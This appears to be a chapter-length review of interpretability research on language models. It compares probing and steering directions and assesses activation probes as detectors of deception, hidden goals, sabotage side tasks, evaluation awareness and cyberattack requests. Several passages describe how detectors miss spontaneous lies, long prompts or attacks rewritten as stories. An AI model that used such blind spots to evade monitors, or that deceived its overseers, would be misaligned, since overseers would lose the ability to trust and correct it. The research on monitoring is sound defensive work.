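Even with a perfect comparison, a patch supports a claim about subject number only if the two activations differ in no other way that matters. Similarly, a trial of a pill with two ingredients may prove that the pill works without showing which ingredient is responsible. Crossed inputs make it more plausible that number is the only relevant difference, because they separate it from the other features the researcher has thought of. But even "author" and "authors" differ in spelling and frequency, so researchers should repeat the test with many nouns.

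To generalise patching results beyond the tested sentences, researchers need a suitable sample, and their conclusions carry the usual statistical uncertainty. Those conclusions apply only to the kinds of input in the sample. A site that carries subject number in sentences like "The author near the teacher ___ happy" may matter less in "The author that admires the teacher ___ happy", where the verb "admires" also reveals the subject's number.

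## Whether the best predicting direction is the best one to push

*Steering* needs only a direction v and a strength α, whereas activation patching needs a second run to copy from. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, and the later layers compute from the result. If v comes from a probe for positive sentiment, a positive α should make the model's text more favourable and a negative α should make it less favourable.

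Moving an activation along a probe's direction doesn't show whether the model uses the concept unless we make further assumptions. Researchers often conclude that the model uses the concept if the push changes behaviour in the way the concept would, and they may conclude that it doesn't if nothing happens. Some early experiments made the first conclusion seem reliable.

### Early successes

In one early success, Giulianelli and colleagues used probes for grammatical number to improve their LSTM's verb agreement. Before the intervention, the LSTM got agreement right in 78% of natural test sentences and 71% of nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The researchers intervened just after the subject because, in sentences the network got wrong, the number information was often faulty from that point on.

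The board game Othello provided a more demanding test. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could recover the board from its activations, and edits based on those probes changed its moves.

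Linear probes seemed to fail at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, with about 75% accuracy. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose to more than 99%. They then steered the network by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for one square at every layer, and compared the moves it now favoured with the legal moves on the edited board. Steering reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

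This is strong evidence because flipping one disc in Othello makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board. A push that only damaged the network, or made it favour a few particular moves, could hardly produce the right set of moves in 1,000 different positions.

Even so, a network may respond to a push along a direction it does not need in ordinary play. From about mid-game, Othello-GPT often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes decodable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty. Steering still worked in those positions, with 0.11 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello, which shows that the layout can be decoded but not that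 the models use it.

Experiments on truthfulness gave the first sign that different directions work best for probing and steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes two of them. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried to make a model more truthful by adding directions to the outputs of selected attention heads. The mean difference between true and false examples worked much better than the weights of a logistic regression probe. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a similar result for Llama-2 in 2024. In the smallest model, the mean difference was worse than logistic regression at classifying statements as true or false, but better for steering.

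### Predicting and pushing in two coordinates

The two-coordinate activation from earlier sections shows how this can happen. Its coordinates are h₁ = z + d and h₂ = d, where z is the concept and d is a disturbance, and the network's output is h₁ + h₂. For five directions of length one, the table gives the share of examples each direction classifies correctly and the change in the output from adding it to the activation.

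| Direction | Correct predictions of z | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1)/√2, the perfect probe | 100% | 0 |
| (2, −1)/√5 | 84% | 0.45 |
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 69% | 1.00 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 60% | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 1.00 |

A step along the perfect probe raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays the same. Yet the network uses z, because its output equals z + 2d. So a network may still use a concept even if pushing along the probe's direction doesn't change its output.

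Steering can also change the output when the network doesn't use the concept. If the output were h₂ alone, changing z would have no effect, because h₂ contains only the disturbance. But a unit step along the perfect probe would lower the output by 0.71, because the probe's weight on h₂ is negative. A researcher who pushed along this probe would get the wrong answer for both networks.

The mean difference gives the right answer for both. When z goes from −1 to +1 and d stays fixed, the activation changes by exactly (2, 0), so adding the mean difference has the same effect on the activation as changing the concept. This requires z to be the only thing that differs, on average, between the two groups of examples. In the nearest-noun network something else differs too, so steering along the mean difference would again lead us to credit the wrong concept.

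The last two rows of the table show that a large effect proves little by itself. The direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the output furthest but barely predicts z. The direction (0, 1) moves it as much as the mean difference does but carries no information about z. Any direction the output is sensitive to will steer the network. Researchers therefore need to check that the push has the particular consequences the concept would have, as in Othello, and compare it with pushes along other directions.

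### From the probe to the mean difference

Comparing directions fairly is harder in a real model, because a stronger push usually has a larger effect on everything. Sadeghi and Becker therefore choose the strength of each push so that every direction has the same small side effect, which they measure as the change in the model's next-word probabilities after 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. This prevents a direction from looking better only because it disturbs the model more.

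Earlier studies had compared one probe with one mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two, given by

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w_λ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label, so it resembles the Fisher discriminant, a standard probe. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction of w_λ approaches that of the mean difference. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average variance per dimension among examples with the same label. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 4, and λ = τ gives the direction (2, −1)/√5 in the table.

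The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at one layer slightly before the middle of each. The truthfulness probe had to separate true from false answers to a set of questions, and the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment probe used customer reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

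In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The last two columns of the table give the steering effect at λ = τ, where probing is at or near its best, divided by the steering effect of the mean difference. In the "matched" experiments, the probe and the steering prompts used the same kind of text.

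| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

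The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the direction at λ = τ had about a quarter of the mean difference's steering effect.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the range of best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the range of best probing directions, and in 55 the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where adding the mean difference did not make true answers more likely. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two datasets, so the results are far from independent.

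The exact position of the best steering direction is much less certain. In the original sentiment experiments, some intermediate directions steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Gemma's value of 1.30 for truthfulness arose mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt made the mean difference much weaker. In that experiment, too, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

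A simple calculation accounts for most of the pattern. If the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, a direction's effect is proportional to the strength of the push times the direction's cosine with the mean difference. At λ = τ the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the side-effect budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen, this predicts an effect of 0.33, close to the measured 0.25. Across the whole range of directions, correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.91 to 1.00. The calculation was less accurate for Gemma, where it predicted 0.33 for truthfulness at λ = τ and the measured effect was 0.64.

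### The parallel with ridge regression

Apart from their length, the directions w_λ are the weights from a ridge regression of the label on the activation, with λ serving as the penalty. In both settings, the penalty that gives the best predictions on new data is a poor choice for the causal question.

The parallel ends there, because the two causal questions require moving λ in opposite directions from its best value for prediction. A researcher who wants the effects of x₁ and x₂ on y should use no penalty, since shrinkage biases the coefficients. For steering, the best penalty was usually ten or more times larger than the best one for prediction. A larger penalty helps because it turns the probe's filter into the pattern the concept leaves in the activation.

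Prediction also needs some penalty in a real model, because activations have thousands of dimensions and the researchers estimated the covariance from fewer examples than dimensions. In the two-coordinate example, the covariance is known exactly, so the probe that predicts best has a λ close to zero.

No value of λ can guarantee a good steering direction, because the formula does not use the model's output. It would give the same directions for the network that outputs h₁ + h₂ as for the one that outputs h₂. Sadeghi and Becker also warn that λ = τ does not balance probing and steering in general, because another way of estimating the covariance would place the directions differently.

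Probing and steering directions also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, using text unrelated to either concept, then used it to transfer the directions. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their advantage over guessing. The mean difference kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two percentages measure different things. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than unrelated text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

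### Behaviours that do not fit the pattern

The mean difference is not always the better direction for steering. Bajwa and Poesio compared it with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three concepts: deception, high-stakes situations and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user's false claim. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was the best detector on unfamiliar data, but the mean difference steered best. For sycophancy, the best detector was a mean difference taken at the last word of the reply, and the best direction for steering came from a variant of logistic regression that learns which words to weight most.

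The reversal may come from how they built the directions. The sycophantic and honest replies in their data differ mainly in the final word or two. For steering, they computed the mean difference from averages over the whole reply, which dilutes that contrast. They did not steer with the version computed from the last word, which had detected sycophancy best.

Their results for high stakes also need some caution, because they scaled each direction by the gap between examples with and without the behaviour and did not equalise side effects. At the largest strength, the mean difference direction shifted the model's judgement on unfamiliar conversations about four times as far as the logistic regression direction did. But it also reduced the coherence of the model's text to 3.9 out of 10, while text steered with the other directions stayed about as coherent as before. Some of its larger effect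 may therefore come from disrupting the model more.

Bajwa and Poesio measured steering in two ways, and the results often disagreed. They asked the steered model whether a given conversation showed the behaviour, and they had a second model rate the behaviour in text the steered model wrote. On the unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, steering with the mean difference moved the model's answers by more than the full gap between low-stakes and high-stakes examples, but raised the rating of its text only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. For sycophancy, steering with the mean difference at one strength raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4 but moved the model's answers in the opposite direction. Saying that steering along a direction "works" is therefore incomplete without saying which behaviour changed.

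### Knowing that an entity is invented

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme mismatch in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real entities and invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000), as did the mean difference. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities, and adding the mean difference to its activations made it refuse even less often.

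They also built a detecting direction from the model's output weights by contrasting cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "The". Pushing along this direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing the model to refuse any real questions. "Failed control" is too strong a term for this result, though one might have expected a larger reduction from a perfect detector.

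The labels may explain why the mean difference backfired. They recorded whether an entity was real, and Gemma usually responds to an invented entity by making something up. Pushing the model towards its typical activation for invented entities could well encourage that response. Sadeghi and Becker got a different result when they steered three models towards "unknown" on general-knowledge questions. Their labels came from the models' own answers, and the models had declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions labelled "unknown".

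Adding the mean difference for "unknown" made the models decline more often. On questions where their wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the share of refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for random directions with the same side effect. The probe's direction did almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma. These effects on refusal are less surprising than they would be if the labels recorded only what exists, because the labels largely record refusal.

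Galeone and colleagues also describe a single direction that both detects and steers. When asked for JSON, a data format that starts with a brace or bracket, Gemma always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the code marks from those for an opening brace and added the result in layers 20 to 25. This removed the code marks from every answer, and none of 100 random directions did the same. The direction also separated activations that led to code marks from those that led to plain JSON.

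This success is less informative than it looks because the researchers built the direction from the weights that determine which of the two symbols the model outputs, so pushing along it in the last layers was almost bound to change the output. When they instead computed a direction from the activations, as one does for an ordinary probe, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked.

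Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction does not predict whether the detector will steer. In four models, the cosine between their detecting direction for invented entities and a direction for refusal was between 0.12 and 0.20, even though one of these models refused every question about an invented entity and others usually made up an answer. They also measured the angle for JSON and for invented entities in the same way, using detectors computed from activations. The cosine was close to zero for both, although only the JSON format was easy to steer.

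The two-coordinate example shows that a direction's angle to the mean difference doesn't determine how much a step along it changes the output. The directions (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2 are both at 45 degrees to the mean difference, but a step along one leaves the output unchanged, while a step along the other changes it by 1.41. Many directions can also detect the same concept, so there is no single detecting direction whose angle we could measure. In Gemma, the two nearly perfect detectors of invented entities were almost perpendicular.

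Galeone and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects the concept. The JSON direction detected its concept almost perfectly, but the refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, and a researcher can apply this test only after finding a direction that steers.

They also tried rotating the detecting direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 questions about real things. This shows that steering helped, but not that the rotation did, because they compared these figures only with no steering. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction had produced 85% refusals and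 the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction may combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't. A sparse autoencoder offers one way to separate them. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions dᵢ stay the same for all inputs, while the strengths fᵢ change with the input and are mostly zero. Each direction together with its strength is a *feature*. Researchers hope many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of word.

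A probe's score is then approximately a sum over features, w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …, where w·dᵢ is the weight of feature i. *Decodability is Not Causality* decomposed a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B this way, using 16,384 features at layer 20. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true, and the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

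The study ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change in fᵢ moves the model's preference between the answers "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But most of the features with the largest weights in the probe were not among those the output is most sensitive to.

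The researchers then deleted groups of features from the activation and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Deleted from the activation | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings (16 to 54 features) | 13 to 27% |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The whole probe direction | 18% |

Deleting the features that were high only in the probe's ranking had little effect on the answers, although it changed the probe's score much more than deleting the shared features did. We would expect the shared features to have some advantage in changing answers, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. But influence on the output was not enough by itself, because deleting the 16 features that ranked highest for it changed only 5% of answers. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements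 and tested on the other half, the gap was narrower. Deleting the shared features changed 12% of answers, and deleting those high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%.

The last row of the table shows that deleting the whole probe direction changed 18% of answers, so this direction does affect what the model outputs. But the weights w·dᵢ are a poor guide to which features produce that effect, because a feature with a large weight contributes nothing when its strength is zero.

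The changed answers also leave some doubt about whether the shared features carry information about truth. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model had been instructed to deceive, so its accuracy was only 40% before the deletion, and it fell to 33% afterwards. The features may have supplied evidence for "True", or they may just have made the model more likely to answer "True" regardless of the statement.

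An ordinary logistic regression probe would have been even harder to break down into features. Its accuracy on the training data stayed at 98% or above with every penalty the researchers tried, but its most important features changed. The top 30 features of a strongly penalized probe overlapped little with those of an unpenalized one. As with correlated predictors in regression, many sets of weights predict almost equally well, so the list of features a probe relies on depends partly on an arbitrary choice of penalty.

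### Tracing the probe and the next word separately

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the computations that produce a probe's score. They used *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the output of a network's MLPs from their input. Transcoders let researchers trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers, and finally to the probability of the next word. Palit and colleagues also traced contributions to the probe's score, then deleted the features that appeared in only one of the two traces.

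For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, deleting the features found only in the probe's trace lowered the average probe score from 103 to 41 but never changed the most likely next word. Deleting the features found only in the next word's trace changed that word every time and left the probe's score almost the same. Across all four concepts tested, this second kind of deletion changed the next word in 92 to 100% of cases.

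Their probes were mean differences, so using a filter where a pattern was needed does not explain the result. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the features found only in the probe's trace lowered the score from 42 to 30 and changed the next word in a quarter of cases. Deleting the features shared by both traces lowered it to 3 and changed the next word in two thirds of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the probe-only features for truthfulness hardly affected even the probe's score.

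Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and produces its output through largely separate mechanisms. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the next word often has little to do with the concept. In one of their examples, a report quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform", after which the model may predict "removed". Deleting the features that favour "removed" will change that prediction. Even if deleting the toxicity features leaves it unchanged, the model may still use them later in the text, or when a user asks whether the message was offensive.

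## When prediction is the goal: probes as detectors

A developer who wants an alarm for deception, mistakes or harmful requests needs a probe that predicts them well, and does not have to prove that the network uses the concept. A barometer is useful to a sailor in the same way, even though it has no effect on the weather. Judging a detector by its predictions fits Shmueli's demand that researchers decide whether to explain or predict before they build a model. If the goal is prediction, a failed erasure or steering experiment does not count against the probe.

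A probe can detect behaviour from activations that played no part in causing it. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of agents running on Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. One probe detected falsified information with an AUROC of 0.979.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much a detector gains from reading the activations that produced the behaviour. They gave models two-option questions with and without a hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output, and trained monitors to predict whether the addition had changed the answer. The monitors were small sets of added weights, more flexible than linear probes. Across four models, monitors that read activations from the original run had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and those that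 read activations from a second run on the same text in a different layout had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97. Monitors that read a paraphrase scored 0.87 to 0.91.

The original activations helped noticeably more on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's answer. The small average gap means that a detector can do nearly as well without them. The gap could be small even if the original activations were important to the model, because the second run probably repeats much of the first run's computation.

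### Detectors in use

Probes appeal to developers mainly because they take little compute. The model already computes its activations, so a linear probe adds only a weighted sum. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

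A system built at Anthropic runs a linear probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to catch dangerous information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system decides whether to flag it using a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Refusing 5.5% of requests would be intolerable, but the developers could set the probe's threshold low because a high score only triggers a second check.

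The trial shows how rarely the system would interfere with ordinary users. The evidence that it stops attacks comes from testers, who made about 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. One of their probes is linear and averages its score over the whole prompt. The probe they selected for further study scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. The table gives the error rates of both probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

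| Type of prompt | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Harmless coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The selected probe had an overall error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Gemini the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

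The strongest results for deception come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. They then tested the probes on agents doing legitimate tasks. Some agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

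On two benchmarks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. These probes are highly nonlinear. One is a small transformer that reads several layers and many positions at once, so we can infer little from its success about where or how the model represents deception.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case in which the text alone could not reveal which model was lying. Two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but one of them had acquired that goal in training. The probe separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. With a single pair of models, the probe might have detected some other difference between them. In a related test, however, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an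 AUROC of up to 0.997.

### From a score to an alarm

A probe used as an alarm also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't take into account. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979, and it caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found similar gaps. Monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests and 0.935 for predicting refusals, but at thresholds intended to allow 5% false alarms, they caught 64% and 72% of cases, respectively. Another monitor, tested on agents that encounter planted instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions.

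The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose an agent makes ten harmless attempts at a task, and each has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm on that task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Setting a threshold also takes data. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among m harmless tasks. If more than 5% of all harmless tasks would score above it, the chance of drawing m tasks without one of them is less than 0.95ᵐ. That bound falls below 5% only when m is at least 59, so the developer needs at least 59 tasks to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. One of Gao's benchmarks had 23 harmless tasks for this purpose, too few to establish even a 10% limit with that confidence, so Gao set no threshold.

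Gao wants developers to settle five things before they test a monitor: the target, the timing, what counts as one case, the baseline and the rule for choosing the threshold. This is how Shmueli's demand applies to detectors in practice. "Prediction" is too vague a goal, because a probe that ranks transcripts very well can still be useless as an alarm.

### When the correlation changes

A detector that relies on a correlate fails when the correlation changes. If someone carries a barometer up a mountain, its reading falls whether or not a storm is coming. A person who knows how barometers work can predict this, even though a long record of readings at sea level would not show it. Causal knowledge therefore helps people judge where they can trust a detector, even if they only use it to predict.

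Lie detectors have failed in this way, as did the truth probes in Jayabahu's game when they tracked the prescribed answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight linear probes from earlier work. In typical training data, true statements also tend to be more likely than false ones, to match the beliefs of the character the model is playing, and to follow instructions. The researchers built three test sets that reverse these links. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to judge the answers "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

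Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after being trained on elementary facts, including examples where the true answer conflicts with an instruction.

A detector can also score well on average and still fail on the cases that matter most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. The detector separated truthful responses from lies told under instruction with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but its AUROCs for spontaneous lies were only 0.53 to 0.72. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, so a detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the spontaneous ones would still score about 0.98. The agents that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for sabotage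 were also following instructions, so those results may overstate how well the probes would catch an agent acting on its own.

Different kinds of deception may need different detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts that tell Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive. Both prompts in a pair are followed by the same factual statement, and the probe uses only the part before the statement becomes true or false. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer, the set of facts and the choice of positions each accounted for less than 3%. The prompts are the only difference between the two classes, so they largely determine what the probe learns to detect.

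On ten test datasets, probes with the standard prompt pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote prompt pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard pair. But they used the test results to make that choice, so 0.797 is an upper bound. Picking the best of 23 prompt pairs would raise the score somewhat even if they differed only by chance. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that when the developer knows the type of deception in advance, probes matched to that type often do better.

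Probes trained on part of each test dataset did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that accuracy may come from features specific to each dataset. Even so, the activations contained information that distinguishes honest responses from deceptive ones, so a lack of such information cannot explain the general probes' low scores.

### When testing on new data is enough

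Some failures on new data are unrelated to how the network uses a concept. A linear probe for cyberattacks that averaged its scores across tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the attack takes up 1,000 of them. If each attack token scores +2 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

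A test on long prompts exposed this problem, which erasing or patching the concept of a cyberattack would not have done. The selected probe avoided it by using the highest-scoring stretch of text. Training another kind of probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

Testing was enough here because the researchers knew that users would send long prompts and could make labelled examples of them. If a developer can collect labelled cases from the conditions the detector will run in, and can repeat the test when those conditions change, accuracy on those cases is the right evidence. With only unlabelled traffic, a developer can measure how often the detector raises an alarm, as in Anthropic's trial, but not how many cases it misses.

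The objection is stronger when labelled cases are unavailable. Labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believes, and nobody has examples of deception by models that do not yet exist. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that a probe with a near-perfect score on familiar data can fall below chance on unfamiliar data. Many directions fit a small training set, so training accuracy cannot show which of them will still work there. The developer has to consider the causal question of which features would stay connected to deception under the new conditions.

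Attackers create a similar problem. They can keep changing their attacks in response to the detector, so its results on past attacks are weak evidence of how well it will catch new ones. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 8.6% of plain short ones. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

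Even in these cases, the causal knowledge a detector needs is often about how the model encodes deception, rather than whether it uses that encoding. Deception has to change the activations in much the same way wherever it occurs. If it does, a probe can detect it even where later layers ignore the change. Use matters if the model cannot carry out the behaviour without a certain feature, because an attacker then cannot suppress the feature without also preventing the behaviour. An erasure experiment could support the claim that the feature is necessary, but only for the kinds of input it covered.

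### Detecting a concept and predicting a behaviour

A probe may detect a concept almost perfectly and still fail to predict what the model will do. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small model variants multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. Linear probes distinguished these contexts from the correct versions with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five variants. When the researchers left one type of error out of the probes' training data, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. But the same probes predicted whether the error would make the final answer wrong at or near chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53.

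This second test covered only problems with an injected error, so the error the probes had learned to detect was always present. There was little reason to expect the remaining differences in score to follow the outcome. The test also counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model solved the same problem without the injected error. The models not using extended reasoning solved 23 to 31% of the error-free problems, so most of their wrong answers did not count as failures. The result shows that detecting an error is different from predicting its consequences, but the activations may still contain information about the outcome. Testing that would require a probe trained on the outcome itself.

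Goel and colleagues also used the alarm to trigger repairs. When the model regenerated the corrupted step, the share of problems that set off the alarm fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. The repair made correct answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones. A developer who uses a detector to decide what to fix is again relying on a causal claim, which the detector's AUROC does not support.

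Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe's scores with what models write. They built the probe from the mean difference in activations between prompts that announce a real user and prompts that announce an AI evaluator. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, it separated ordinary conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then gave each model 1,000 test questions, and another model rated from 0 to 3 how much awareness of being tested each output showed. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

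The probe had little variation to track. All 1,000 prompts were test questions, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated 0. The correlation was highest in Qwen3-32B, at 0.19, where about 5.3% of outputs were rated above 0. If each output counts separately, even a probe that ranked all of those outputs above all the others would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.39, so 0.19 is not as weak as it looks. But random directions reached 0.13 in the same model, and they did better than the probe in four of the six models.

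Adding the probe's direction to the activations still raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the steered models. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested, even though it hardly predicts this on ordinary runs.

A developer who wants to predict a behaviour should train the detector on that behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues did this by labelling each example according to whether the hint or planted instruction had changed the model's answer, and their monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on that label. However, the monitors' input also included the answer, so part of the task was to recognise something the model had already done.
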